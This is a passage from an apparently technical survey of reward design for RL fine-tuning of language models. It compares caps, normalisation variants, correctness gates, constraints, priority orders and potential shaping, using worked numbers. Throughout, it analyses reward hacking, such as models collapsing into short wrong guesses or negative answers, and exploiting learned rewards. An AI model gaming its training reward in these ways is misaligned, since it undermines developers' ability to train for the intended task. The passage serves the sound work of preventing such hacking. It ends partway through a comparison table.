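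The pace of the decay is hard to choose in advance. In the policy network that answers correctly with probability p, the gradient of P is p(1 − p). To keep the summary term's gradient at a twentieth of that, λ must be 0.05 when p is 0.5, 0.018 when p is 0.9 and 0.002 when p is 0.99. A schedule that depends only on the step number will decay λ too early for a model that learns slowly and too late for one that learns quickly.

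Group normalisation causes a bigger problem. In the example of eight right answers, half with 400 tokens and half with 600, suppose λ falls linearly from 0.5 to 0 over 1,000 steps. At step 999 the weight is only 0.0005, but the advantages are still ±0.98, and they drop to zero one step later. In such groups, lowering the weight gradually barely changes the advantages until the very end of the run.

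The trailer-editing agent did better when Zhao and colleagues reduced the weight on its process reward to zero, but they had normalised each reward separately, so normalisation didn't cancel the weight. Small weights can also fail when success is scarce, because if A rewards wrong answers, normalisation cancels the weight in groups where every answer is wrong. Reducing the weight can come too late, as it did in the run that stayed stuck on negative answers after the weight on A had reached zero.

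### Caps and flattening curves

A cap can keep a reward term from rising until it outweighs the task. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested caps on a learned reward, the score that a model trained on people's preferences gives to each response. The experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, and another language model judged how often the trained model's responses beat those of the model it started from. Without a cap, the learned reward kept rising while this win rate fell. A lower cap reduced the learned reward and raised the win rate, and so did a stronger KL penalty.

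Fu and colleagues draw two principles from their experiments. A reward should have an upper bound, because the critic predicts very large rewards poorly and its errors make the updates erratic. It should also rise quickly at first and then level off, because they found high scores easier to exploit than low ones. Their method, PAR, applies the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the response's score minus that of a reference response. Training starts near x = 0, where the sigmoid is steepest.

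They also tried a curve that has the same upper bound but rises later, 1/(1 + e^(−3(x−3))). The table compares the slopes of the two curves, which determine how much reward a slightly higher score adds.

| Score x | Slope of PAR's curve | Slope of the late curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A reward curve that is bounded and flattens at high scores can still lead to reward hacking. The curves are equally flat at a score of 5, but training with the late curve gave lower win rates early on and led to reward hacking later. The late curve gives its strongest incentive at high scores, so the model may already have learned to exploit the reward by the time the curve flattens.

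The cap also has to stay fixed. Another method in the comparison limited scores to within one standard deviation of their running average. After one pass through the training data, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, was 0%, compared with 71% for PAR. The running average probably rose with the scores, which raised the cap.

Group normalisation can undo the compression from a smooth curve, but not a hard cap. Suppose four responses score 5 and four score 6. PAR's curve turns these scores into 0.993 and 0.998, and GRPO then gives them advantages of −1 and +1. A hard cap at 5 makes all eight rewards equal, so every advantage is zero. Fu and colleagues found that PAR helped less under GRPO than under PPO. They attribute this to GRPO's lack of a critic, but normalisation may also have contributed.

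A length penalty can have a hard cap as well. Li, Lou and colleagues describe one from DAPO, a variant of GRPO, that applies only near the length limit. With a limit of 8,000 tokens and a buffer of 2,000, an answer of up to 6,000 tokens receives no penalty, one of 7,000 receives half the full penalty, and one of 8,000 or more receives all of it. Once every answer is shorter than 6,000 tokens, the penalty is zero and no longer favors shorter answers.

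Flattening the performance term instead makes it saturate sooner. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes the reward log σ(x), with x again measured from a reference response, so improving a poor response counts for more than improving a good one. Raising x from −3 to −2 adds 0.92 to the reward, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 0.08.

If a designer adds two terms transformed in this way, effort shifts by design to the weaker one. Suppose a response scores 3 for correctness and −1 for clarity. The slopes are then 0.05 and 0.73, so a slight improvement in clarity raises the total reward about 15 times as much as an equal improvement in correctness. This is useful if both scores measure something the designer wants, but if the clarity score is a loose proxy, the transformation increases the incentive to exploit it.

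In experiments by Fu and colleagues, a version of the log-sigmoid reward didn't prevent hacking, and responses from the model trained with it won 48% of the same AlpacaEval comparisons. They applied it to a single learned reward, so the result is weak evidence about how well it balances two terms.

### Changing the normalisation

When normalisation enlarges the auxiliary term, a designer can change the normalisation instead of the rewards. DAPO skips groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Dr.GRPO, another GRPO variant, subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately within the group, multiplies the results by their weights and adds them. It then normalises the totals across the whole batch of prompts.

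The table applies these methods to the eight-response example, where a right answer earns 1 − λ × tokens/1000 and a wrong one earns 0. The last column lists the advantages of the short right answers, the long right answers and the wrong answer. The GDPO figures leave out the final step across the batch.

| Method | All right, λ = 0.001 | All right, λ = 0.5 | One long answer wrong, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
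| GRPO | ±1 | ±1 | +0.54, +0.15, −2.60 |
| DAPO's filter | no update | no update | +0.54, +0.15, −2.60 |
| Dr.GRPO | ±0.0001 | ±0.05 | +0.14, +0.04, −0.66 |
| GDPO | ±0.001 | ±0.5 | +0.45, −0.09, −1.50 |

DAPO's filter removes groups whose answers are all right, as happens at saturation, or all wrong, as happens when success is scarce. In both cases, the auxiliary term would alone determine the update. But filtering wastes samples. At a success rate of 99%, it would take about 13 prompts to get one usable group of eight. The filter also can't protect long right answers in a mixed group if λ is large.

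In *APR*, answers still became much shorter with the filter, although it might also be expected to prevent shortening on problems the model has mastered, where shortening is probably safest. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the filter cut its average MATH-500 answer from 3,112 tokens to 1,513, while accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.7%. The model seems to have learned to write shorter answers on mixed groups and then done the same on easier problems.

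With Dr.GRPO, the weight λ again controls the size of the advantages in groups where every answer is right, so they are 500 times as large at λ = 0.5 as at λ = 0.001. The auxiliary term's share of the update still grows as P saturates, and an optimiser that rescales gradients, such as Adam, can still enlarge the term's effect.

Removing the division can also hinder learning of an auxiliary term that designers want. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs without the division, correctness improved as much as it did with the other methods, but the format reward failed to converge. The format term may have depended on the division to enlarge it when correctness hardly varied within a group.

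GDPO addresses a different weakness of GRPO. In a group of two responses, GRPO gives the better one the same advantage whether it wins on one yes-or-no reward or on both. GDPO normalises each reward separately, so winning on both rewards gives twice the advantage of winning on one. In the tool-use experiment, both rewards ended higher under GDPO than under GRPO. On AIME problems, Liu and colleagues report accuracy up to 6.3% higher for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 2.3% higher for a 4-billion-parameter model.

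When every answer in a group is right, GDPO keeps the weight, but the weight now multiplies a reward measured in standard deviations rather than points. Four answers of 400 tokens and four of 401 would get ±0.5, just as answers of 400 and 600 do. GDPO also delays the weight's cancellation but doesn't prevent it. Once every answer in the batch is right, the standard deviation of the totals is λ, and the final step divides by it, which restores advantages of ±1.

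In the table's mixed group, the wrong answer has no length penalty, so it has the best length score, and separate normalisation turns that into an advantage of +2.29 before weighting. The long right answers have such low length scores that their total advantage is negative. If the designer instead gives each right answer a bonus of λ(1 − tokens/1000), the advantages become +0.77 for the short right answers, +0.25 for the long ones and −3.81 for the wrong one. The preference among right answers is the same under both rewards, but only the penalty discourages the long ones.

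Separate normalisation doesn't stop a model from favouring an easier reward term, as the collapses into short guesses and negative answers showed. Liu and colleagues also found that a model often maximises the easier of two rewards whatever their weights.

### A weight that depends on the error rate

A fixed weight can't suit both easy and hard prompts. *SmartThinker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates a new weight for every group so that no correct answer gets a negative advantage. Its length term A is zero for wrong answers and for correct answers up to a target length. For longer correct answers, A is minus the number of tokens over the target.

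Let e be the share of wrong answers in the group, so that the mean of P is 1 − e. A right answer has a non-negative advantage if its reward is at least the group's mean:

1 + λA ≥ 1 − e + λ mean(A).

The longest right answer has the lowest A, so if it meets the condition, the others do too. Solving for λ gives

λ ≤ e / (mean(A) − min(A)).

SmartThinker uses the largest weight that this condition allows. As errors become rarer, the numerator shrinks towards zero. If the correct answers still vary in length, the denominator doesn't shrink with it, so the allowed weight also falls towards zero.

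The same condition works for the tokens/1000 penalty in the eight-response example. The table assumes that the right answers split about evenly between 400 and 600 tokens.

| Wrong answers | Largest permitted λ |
|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 0.71 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.094 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.010 |
| None | 0 |

In a group of eight, the weight drops straight from 0.71 with one wrong answer to zero with none. All eight rewards are then equal, so the group has no effect, just as under DAPO's filter. Normalisation can enlarge a tiny weight but not a zero weight. All-wrong groups also have no effect, because wrong answers earn no length term.

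The largest permitted weight has a drawback on hard problems, because it gives the longest correct answer an advantage of zero whenever that answer exceeds the target. If only two of eight answers are correct and the longer one exceeds the target, training reinforces only the shorter one. A smaller weight within the same limit would reinforce both.

The target is the estimated length at which answers are most likely to be right. SmartThinker assumes that lengths follow a bell curve, both among all answers and among the right ones. For example, if all answers average 1,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 300, and the right ones average 900 with a standard deviation of 200, the target is 820. Hu and colleagues admit that the assumption is highly idealised.

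They trained three models and tested them on MATH-500, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. The figures below are averages over the three tests.

| Model size | Training steps | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 150 | 60.7% to 61.9% | 9,980 to 5,169 |
| 7 billion | 75 | 73.1% to 74.5% | 8,463 to 5,382 |
| 4 billion | 50 | 88.5% to 89.0% | 13,040 to 7,747 |

With a fixed weight, the smallest model fell to 57.5% accuracy. It also used only 3,644 tokens per answer, so some of the lost accuracy may come from stronger compression rather than from the fixed weight itself. A fairer test would compare the two methods at the same average length.

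SmartThinker's runs were also short, at 150 steps. In the brevity experiments of Lee and colleagues, the model trained with a fixed bonus and no penalty still had 87.8% accuracy at step 400 and collapsed later. SmartThinker's runs therefore can't show that it prevents this kind of collapse, although its weight would fall to zero in groups where every answer is right, and those groups may have caused the collapse.

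### A weight that depends on the remaining headroom

SA-MRPO, the method of Wang and colleagues that shrinks a term's weight as the term saturates, follows GDPO's procedure but multiplies each weight by

(1 − s)^γ,

where s is the term's saturation on a scale from 0 to 1 and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. If γ is 0, nothing changes. If γ is 1, a term at 90% of its range keeps a tenth of its declared weight and a term at 40% keeps six tenths.

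This helps when the auxiliary term is easier and reaches its ceiling first. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to give correct answers and keep them short. The table gives rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over three runs per setting.

| γ | Correctness | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.327 | 0.419 |
| 0 (GDPO) | 0.448 | 0.997 |
| 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.986 |
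| 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.966 |
| 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 |

GDPO brought the length reward within 0.003 of its maximum, and giving up a tenth of that reward raised correctness by nine points. On four outside mathematics tests, the model trained with γ = 0.75 averaged 49.9%, compared with 42.6% for GDPO. The untrained model averaged 47.8%, so training with γ = 0.75 mainly helped by shortening answers from 2,212 tokens to 856.

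In other mathematics experiments with smaller values of γ or more rewards, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, but more of its answers exceeded the length budget in 10 of the 15. Each setting had only one training run. On programming problems, SA-MRPO passed a larger share of the tests than GDPO on three of four benchmarks.

A faulty checker can distort the measure of saturation. If it sometimes gives short answers no length reward, the average length reward falls and the term seems to have more room to improve than it does. Wang and colleagues tested this by setting the length reward to zero for about 30% of responses. In single runs, correctness still fell less under SA-MRPO (2.1 to 2.7 points) than under GDPO (5.9 points), which doesn't use the measure.

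A more basic problem appears when the performance term saturates first. Suppose correctness is at 95% of its range and brevity at 40%, with declared weights of 1 and 0.1. With γ = 1, the effective weights become 0.05 and 0.06, so brevity now outweighs correctness.

This can change which answers training reinforces. In the mixed group of eight, a long correct answer scores +0.38 on correctness and −0.94 on length after the two rewards are normalised separately. Training makes this answer more probable with the declared weights, which give it a total of +0.28, but less probable with the adjusted weights, which give it −0.04. Wang and colleagues derive the value of γ at which this reversal happens. Here it is 0.56, which is below the 0.75 they preferred for the reasoning model.

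This may suit a designer who wants shorter answers once the model has mastered its problems. But SA-MRPO speeds up the shift that a designer trying to protect correctness wants to prevent. One remedy would be to apply the factor only to the auxiliary term, which would then lose weight as it neared its ceiling while correctness kept its full weight.

### Multiplying the task reward instead of adding to it

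GR3, the method of Li, Lou and colleagues, multiplies the task reward by 1/(1 + αz), where z is the answer's relative length, instead of adding a length penalty. A response with no task reward gains nothing from being short, so GR3 removes the incentive for short wrong guesses, whether success is scarce or brevity is just easier to achieve. In their experiments, adding a length penalty lowered the task reward at every weight they tried, while GR3 let the task reward keep improving.

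The product alone doesn't protect against saturation, because length matters most when the task reward is high. GR3 therefore also skips groups in which every response earns the maximum reward. For the remaining groups, Li, Lou and colleagues use a short trial at the start of training to choose α. They pick the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length would almost always keep a non-negative advantage.

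A group whose answers are all correct can't meet that condition unless the answers all have the same length. For example, if α = 0.33 and the group is split evenly between answers of 400 and 600 tokens, they score 0.791 and 0.716, with a mean of 0.754. A correct answer of the average length, 500 tokens, would score only 0.752.

The mathematics results are among the best for any of these guards. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per answer for a 7-billion-parameter model.

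| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4%, 13,213 tokens | 92.1%, 3,994 tokens |
| GRPO, task reward only | 57.1%, 11,079 tokens | 92.1%, 5,006 tokens |
| GR3 | 60.1%, 7,923 tokens | 94.0%, 1,764 tokens |

On programming, GR3 used far fewer tokens than GRPO at this size but scored slightly lower, with 41.6% against 42.4% on one benchmark. When Li, Lou and colleagues trained chat models on a learned reward, answers first got longer, then shorter again as performance levelled off. Training seems to have shifted towards shortening answers after performance saturated, which is the order the designers wanted.

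The calibration doesn't transfer between tasks: the chosen α was 0.33 for mathematics and programming but 0.00133 for chat. Multiplying also works only if the task reward is never negative. If a bad response scores −1, the factor gives −0.79 at 400 tokens and −0.72 at 600, so the model would earn a higher reward by making its bad responses longer. For chat, Li, Lou and colleagues avoid this by first passing the learned reward through the same sigmoid curve as PAR, which keeps it between 0 and 1.

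## Guarding by conditions, constraints and priority

GR3 already departs from a plain sum of rewards, because it rewards brevity only when the response also gets some task reward. Other guards depart further. Some apply the auxiliary term only to responses that pass a test, others hold one term at a set level, and others use the auxiliary term only to choose among policies that perform about equally well.

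### A gate on correctness

Li and colleagues call their gate trust-anchored because one trusted reward, the anchor, decides whether the others count. With correctness as the anchor, a response earns

P(1 + λA)/(1 + λ),

where P and A are each 0 or 1. At λ = 1, the value in their main experiments, a wrong answer scores 0 at any length, a long right answer scores 0.5 and a short right answer scores 1.

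This gate reverses the result in the two-reward model where equal weights always lead GRPO to the auxiliary action. Li and colleagues prove that the average update drives the probability of the task action to 1 from any starting policy and for any positive λ. The proof requires only that honest attempts sometimes succeed and that the auxiliary action doesn't always earn both rewards. A response that earns only A scores 0, the lowest possible reward, so its advantage can never be positive. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes, and in one calculation with ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.95, the switch to the task took 1.2 million updates.

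The table gives the share of test problems that each trained model solved in at least one of four attempts (pass@4).

| Model and auxiliary reward | Correctness only | Plain sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.453 |
| Qwen3-4B, brevity | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answers | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.494 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answers | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.632 |
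| Qwen3-1.7B, fast programs | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.355 |
| Qwen3-4B, fast programs | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.595 |

With the gate, the 4B model's answers averaged 175 tokens, compared with 310 under correctness alone, and its single-attempt accuracy was 43.8% instead of 50.3%. These shorter, less accurate answers earned a higher average under the declared reward. Judging by the rates Li and colleagues report, the gated policy averaged 0.39 under the gated reward, while the correctness-only policy would have averaged 0.31.

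The gate was less effective on two Llama models, where the brevity reward required answers under 128 tokens. Both reached 76.6% accuracy with the correctness reward alone, but only 65.7% and 62.7% with the gate.

Leaving out the constant divisor, the gated reward is P + λPA. Since A is at most 1, a policy's average reward lies between its accuracy and 1 + λ times its accuracy. The policy that maximises the gated reward therefore has at least 1/(1 + λ) of the best attainable accuracy. This guarantees 91% of it at λ = 0.1 but only half at λ = 1. For example, if careful attempts are right 90% of the time but always long, and hasty ones are right 60% of the time and always short, then at λ = 1 careful attempts receive 0.45 on average and hasty ones 0.60, with the divisor included. Careful attempts receive more only if λ is below 0.5. The two-reward model has no such hasty attempts, so the theorem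 doesn't cover this kind of loss.

A stricter gate can be much worse. Li and colleagues also tried rewarding only answers that were both right and short, and the 1.7B model ended up making nine-token guesses with 12.5% accuracy. A bare guess is always short and occasionally right, whereas only 4.3% of the correctness-only model's answers were both right and short. The reward for long right answers is therefore essential to the trust-anchored rule.

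A model can still give many short wrong answers after the reward for them is removed. In the gated 1.7B model, 39% of all answers were short and wrong, compared with about 7% in the correctness-only model. The brevity the gated model learned on problems it could solve seems to have carried over to problems it couldn't, where the length of a wrong answer doesn't affect its score.

### How the anchor is chosen by policy drift

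Most designers know which reward term scores the task, but Li and colleagues propose a test for those who don't. They train the original model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measure how far each trained model has drifted, and choose the reward that caused the least drift. They reason that an exploitable reward causes more drift because it pulls the model towards strange behaviour it almost never showed before.

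They measure the reverse KL divergence per token. It takes responses from the trained model and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each token is under the trained model than under the original. The forward version uses responses from the original model, which rarely contain the new behaviour. Suppose training shifts 5% of a model's responses to a kind that the original produced once in a million responses. If all other responses are treated as one group, the reverse divergence for whole responses is about 0.49 and the forward divergence is about 0.05. If the original produced that kind once in a billion responses, the reverse divergence rises to 0.84 and the forward divergence stays the same.

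In all eight comparisons, covering two models and four auxiliary rewards, correctness caused less reverse drift, by factors of 2.8 to 23. Brevity would have been the anchor for the 4B model under the forward measure, with a drift of 0.15 against 0.68 for correctness.

The test selects the reward whose best behaviour was already common, which may not be the most important reward. In the two-reward model, the drift after full training on one reward is −ln p, where p is the probability that the original policy gave to the winning action. If the same formula applied to a model that formats 90% of its answers properly and solves 30% of the problems, the drift would be 0.11 for format and 1.20 for correctness, so the test would select format. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true goal.

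### When every answer passes the gate

When every answer in a group is correct, they all qualify for the brevity reward, so the gate no longer protects correctness. As with the plain sum, group normalisation then rescales the differences in brevity reward to the same scale, whether λ is 0.01 or 1.

A large λ can make training discourage long right answers while a group still contains a wrong answer. Suppose a group has four short right answers, three long right ones and one wrong one. At λ = 1, the advantages are +0.90 for the short right answers, −0.54 for the long right ones and −1.98 for the wrong one. At λ = 0.01, the long right answers would get +0.36.

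The Qwen experiments don't test this weakness well. The 1.7B and 4B models' accuracy on mathematics stayed at or below about 50%, so groups with only right answers were probably a minority. The Llama models, which were right more often, had larger losses, but their 128-token limit may also have been too tight for careful reasoning.

The brevity runs of Lee and colleagues are more relevant, since their fixed bonus also applied only to right answers and one of two seeds still collapsed. With a bonus of at most 0.3, the best policy under the declared reward would keep at least 1/1.3 of the attainable accuracy, which means scoring about 68% on MATH-500, but the collapsed run ended at 59.6%. Limiting the bonus to right answers can therefore make the declared reward fairly safe, but training can still collapse. Skipping groups in which every answer is right would help, as would dropping the division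 by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues' theorem also holds without that division.

### Rules that react to falling or rising performance

ACOER, an adaptive method by Lee and colleagues, combines a gate with a controller that adjusts the weight on brevity. The controller raises the weight by 2% per step while accuracy holds and cuts it by 5% when accuracy falls. The weight starts at 0.02 and stays between 0.01 and 0.5. After 200 warm-up steps, the controller compares a moving average of accuracy with its value 100 steps earlier and counts a drop of 2 points or more as a fall.

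The weight takes about 163 steps to rise from 0.02 to its ceiling if accuracy holds, and about 77 steps to drop from the ceiling to its minimum if accuracy then falls for long enough.

The bonus also depends on a moving token budget, set at 85% of the recent average length of correct answers but never below 512 tokens. If correct answers have averaged 2,000 tokens, the budget is 1,700, and an 850-token answer gets about 70% of the full bonus. As correct answers get shorter, the budget shrinks, so an answer of a given length gets a smaller bonus.

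Training cut the model's answers on MATH-500 from an average of 5,553 tokens to 2,134, and accuracy fell from 88.8% to 88.4%. On the hardest of the test's five levels, accuracy fell more, from 78.4% to 74.6%. The controller tracks average accuracy, so it may not react to such a loss if results on easier problems improve.

The controller also misses slow declines. If accuracy fell steadily by 1.9 points per 100 steps, the controller would never lower the weight, and the model would lose 19 points over 1,000 steps. The controller can't switch the bonus off completely either, which would be necessary for groups in which every answer is right.

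*EvoIdeator* (2026) does the opposite and drops the secondary criteria when the primary ones are nearly met. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model to write research proposals, and another language model judges each proposal on nine yes-or-no criteria. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, awareness of risks and a sound method. The other four cover layout, writing, innovation and length. If a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number it meets out of all nine.

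This removes the auxiliary terms near the ceiling, where saturation would give them the most influence. But the reward as printed also drops at the threshold.

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |

A proposal that meets three primary criteria and all the secondary ones earns 7 points, while a perfect proposal earns only 5. A policy that maximised this reward would leave two primary criteria unmet. Adding 4 points to the reward of every proposal above the threshold would fix the order, since those proposals would then earn 8 or 9.

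The experiment may not have exposed the flaw, because few proposals seem to have reached the threshold. After one round of feedback, the trained model met about 3.2 primary criteria on average, and the untrained model met 2.7. These scores come from a different judge than the one used in training, so the training scores could have been higher.

Compliance with the length limits fell from 33% to 18%, which *EvoIdeator* attributes to the priority on scientific rigour. That explanation is incomplete, because innovation and writing are also secondary criteria and both improved. Length also counts as much as any primary criterion below the threshold.

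Which approach to choose depends on the purpose of the auxiliary term. ACOER suits designers who want shorter answers once accuracy is secure. A corrected version of the EvoIdeator rule would suit designers who want secondary criteria to guide early learning but not to shape the final policy.

### Constraints and weights that adjust themselves

A constraint lets designers specify a result instead of a weight. They might ask for the shortest answers that keep accuracy at or above 95%, which means maximising A subject to P ≥ 0.95. Training can handle this by maximising

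A + μ(P − 0.95),

where μ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that changes during training. After each round, μ rises in proportion to the shortfall if P is below 0.95 and falls if P is above it, but never goes below zero.

In the fixed-budget example with 10 units of effort, the best split for a given μ puts ln μ units into P, so P = 1 − 1/μ. Suppose μ starts at 10 and changes by 100 times the shortfall after each round. Dividing the objective by μ gives the fixed weight λ on A that would produce the same split.

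| Round | μ | P | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 0.933 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 0.940 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 0.943 | 0.057 |
| Limit | 20.0 | 0.950 | 0.050 |

The constraint sets the weight that the designer would otherwise have to guess. But performance tends to settle at the floor, even if the model could do better. A model with 99% accuracy exceeds the 95% floor, so μ falls until accuracy drops to about 95%. If the model can't reach 95%, μ keeps growing and the auxiliary term eventually has almost no influence.

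Multipliers also have the weighted sum's difficulty with non-convex parts of the Pareto front. In the example with thorough, medium and terse answers, the medium policy is the right choice for a floor of P = 0.70, but training would probably swing between thorough and terse answers, or mix them, as μ moved above and below 2.5.

With group normalisation, raising μ can't weaken the push from A in groups where every answer is right. The constraint can still act through groups with both right and wrong answers, but these become rare as accuracy nears 100%.

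The reverse constraint maximises P while holding A at or above a target. With 10 units of effort and a target of A = 2, the best split puts 8 units into P. P then reaches 0.9997, compared with 0.90 under the plain sum with λ = 0.1. This constraint suits an auxiliary term that is useful only up to a point, because exceeding the target adds no reward.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applies similar reasoning to learned rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the method and adapts it to a single language-model reward. The designer first finds the proxy point, the learned-reward score beyond which further gains no longer improve a more trusted measure. In the adaptation, the designer finds this point by doing a preliminary training run without a KL penalty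 and plotting the trusted measure against the learned reward. The main run then keeps the policy close to its starting point while requiring the learned reward to reach that score.

This addresses overoptimisation directly because a score above the proxy point has no value in itself. But it requires a trusted measure, and the proxy point may move if the designer changes the other rewards or the training data.

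Li and colleagues used a version of this method in the constrained reward that left their 1.7B model at 2.5% accuracy with negative answers. The reward set a target for A but no minimum for correctness. Because so few correct answers were negative, a model that met the target of one half could be right at most about 55% of the time. At the start, fewer than 1% of the model's answers were negative, so each update raised the weight on A by about 0.025, from an initial 0.5. The constraint therefore strengthened the push towards negative answers until half of the responses had them.

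Li and colleagues didn't test constraints that protect correctness, so we can infer little about them from this result. Such a constraint could also react too slowly. With the same step size, a floor of 30% and a starting accuracy of 6.8%, the weight on correctness would rise by about 0.012 per update and need more than 40 updates to rise by 0.5. The constrained reward that Li and colleagues tested did better with brevity on the two Llama models, where accuracy stayed above 60%.

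### Priority orders and why they need a tolerance

A lexicographic order ranks policies by P first and uses A only to break ties, as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári developed an early version for reinforcement learning in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998). *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) extends it to modern algorithms and proves that these algorithms converge under certain conditions.

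In the simplest version, the agent separately estimates the future P and the future A that each action would bring. In each state, it discards every action whose estimated P is more than a tolerance τ below the highest, then picks the remaining action with the highest estimated A. The 1998 algorithm is the special case with τ = 0.

Without a tolerance, A would rarely matter, because the estimated values of two actions that are equally good for the task would almost never match exactly. If the agent estimates them at 0.9003 and 0.8999, it will choose the first because of noise, however much better the second is on A. Real differences can also be too small to care about, as in the fixed-budget example, where strict priority leaves nothing for A.

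The tolerance must not be too large either. The convergence theorem requires it to be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions in a state. Read literally, this rules out exact ties, so P alone would decide every action. Skalse and colleagues presumably mean the smallest difference between unequal values. They note that designers generally can't know this limit in advance.

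They also guarantee that, for any positive tolerance τ, the loss of P in the limit is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.1, a hundred times the tolerance, because the agent can give up a little at every step.

For systems that adjust a policy directly, Skalse and colleagues turn the priority order into a constraint. The system learns to maximise P, records the level it reaches, and then maximises A while keeping P within τ of that level. In practice both stages run together, and the system learns A more slowly. The designer doesn't have to know the attainable level of performance in advance.

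Another reason this version needs a tolerance is that the multiplier method relies on Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to satisfy the constraint with room to spare. No policy can exceed the maximum of P, so a tolerance of zero leaves no room. The table shows the effect in the fixed-budget example with 10 units of effort.

| Tolerance τ | Resulting P | Effort on A | Multiplier needed |
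|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 7.0 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 3.1 | 957 |
| 0 | 0.99995 | 0 | about 22,000 |

The gradient of P is zero at a smooth peak, so no finite multiplier on P can keep the policy exactly there if A has even a small nonzero gradient at that point.

A priority order limits how much measured performance A can displace, but A still determines which policy is chosen within the tolerance. Of the two equally correct tutors in the example, this method would choose the one that gives only the bare result, just as the weighted sum does. The recorded level can also be too low if P has stalled at a temporary plateau, and the system would then treat a poor policy as good enough and start improving A. Skalse and colleagues add that their guarantees apply to the final policy and not to behaviour during training.

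### Shaping terms that cancel

Some auxiliary terms only help a system learn the task, so designers don't want them to affect the final policy at all. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to build such a term. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might estimate how close the agent is to finishing. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

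F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every other potential between the first and last states cancels in the same way, leaving γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If every final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions can't change where it started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

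Suppose a robot is three steps from its goal, the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and there is no discounting. A step towards the goal earns 1 point and a step away loses 1. The direct route earns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and a route with one step back earns 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If steps closer earned 1 point but steps away lost nothing, the longer route would earn 4 points, and the robot could collect unlimited reward by moving back and forth.

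This result doesn't depend on λ or on whether P has saturated, because multiplying a potential by λ gives another potential. Ng and colleagues also prove that if the designer doesn't know the task reward or how actions change the environment, no other extra reward based on state transitions is guaranteed to preserve the best policies.

Shaping can still speed up or slow down learning, because it rewards progress before the task is finished. This effect disappears in the usual form of GRPO, which gives each response one total reward. All responses to a prompt start from the same state, so an undiscounted shaping term adds the same constant to each total and leaves the advantages unchanged. Shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps.

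Many auxiliary aims can't take this form because designers want them to change the final policy. A penalty of 0.001 per token, for example, would require the potential to fall by 0.001 with each token, leaving it 0.5 lower after 500 tokens. Because every answer must end at the same potential, the final step would have to return the whole penalty, and the model would gain nothing from a shorter answer.

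A preference for a certain format or tone and a penalty for lasting side effects both cancel in the same way. If the designer gives different final states different potentials to avoid this, the term can change which policy is best. A standard novelty bonus doesn't fit this form either, because an agent that loops through unfamiliar states and returns to its starting point keeps a positive total bonus.

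Signs of progress are better candidates for the potential. In a geometry problem, for example, the potential could rise with each useful line the model draws and return to zero when it answers. The model would get early feedback on its constructions, but no lasting reason to draw lines that don't help.

### How the guards compare

The table includes the changes to weights, scales and caps as well as the guards that give up the plain sum.

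| Guard | Cause it addresses | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lower or decaying weight | Saturation, or an easier auxiliary term | Normalisation cancels the weight in uniform groups |
| Fixed hard cap on A | An auxiliary term that can outweigh the task | A can still grow and do harm below the cap |
| Skipping uniform groups | Normalisation when success is universal or absent | Habits learned on mixed groups spread to other prompts |
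| No division by the standard deviation | Normalisation that enlarges small differences | A's share of the update still grows at saturation |
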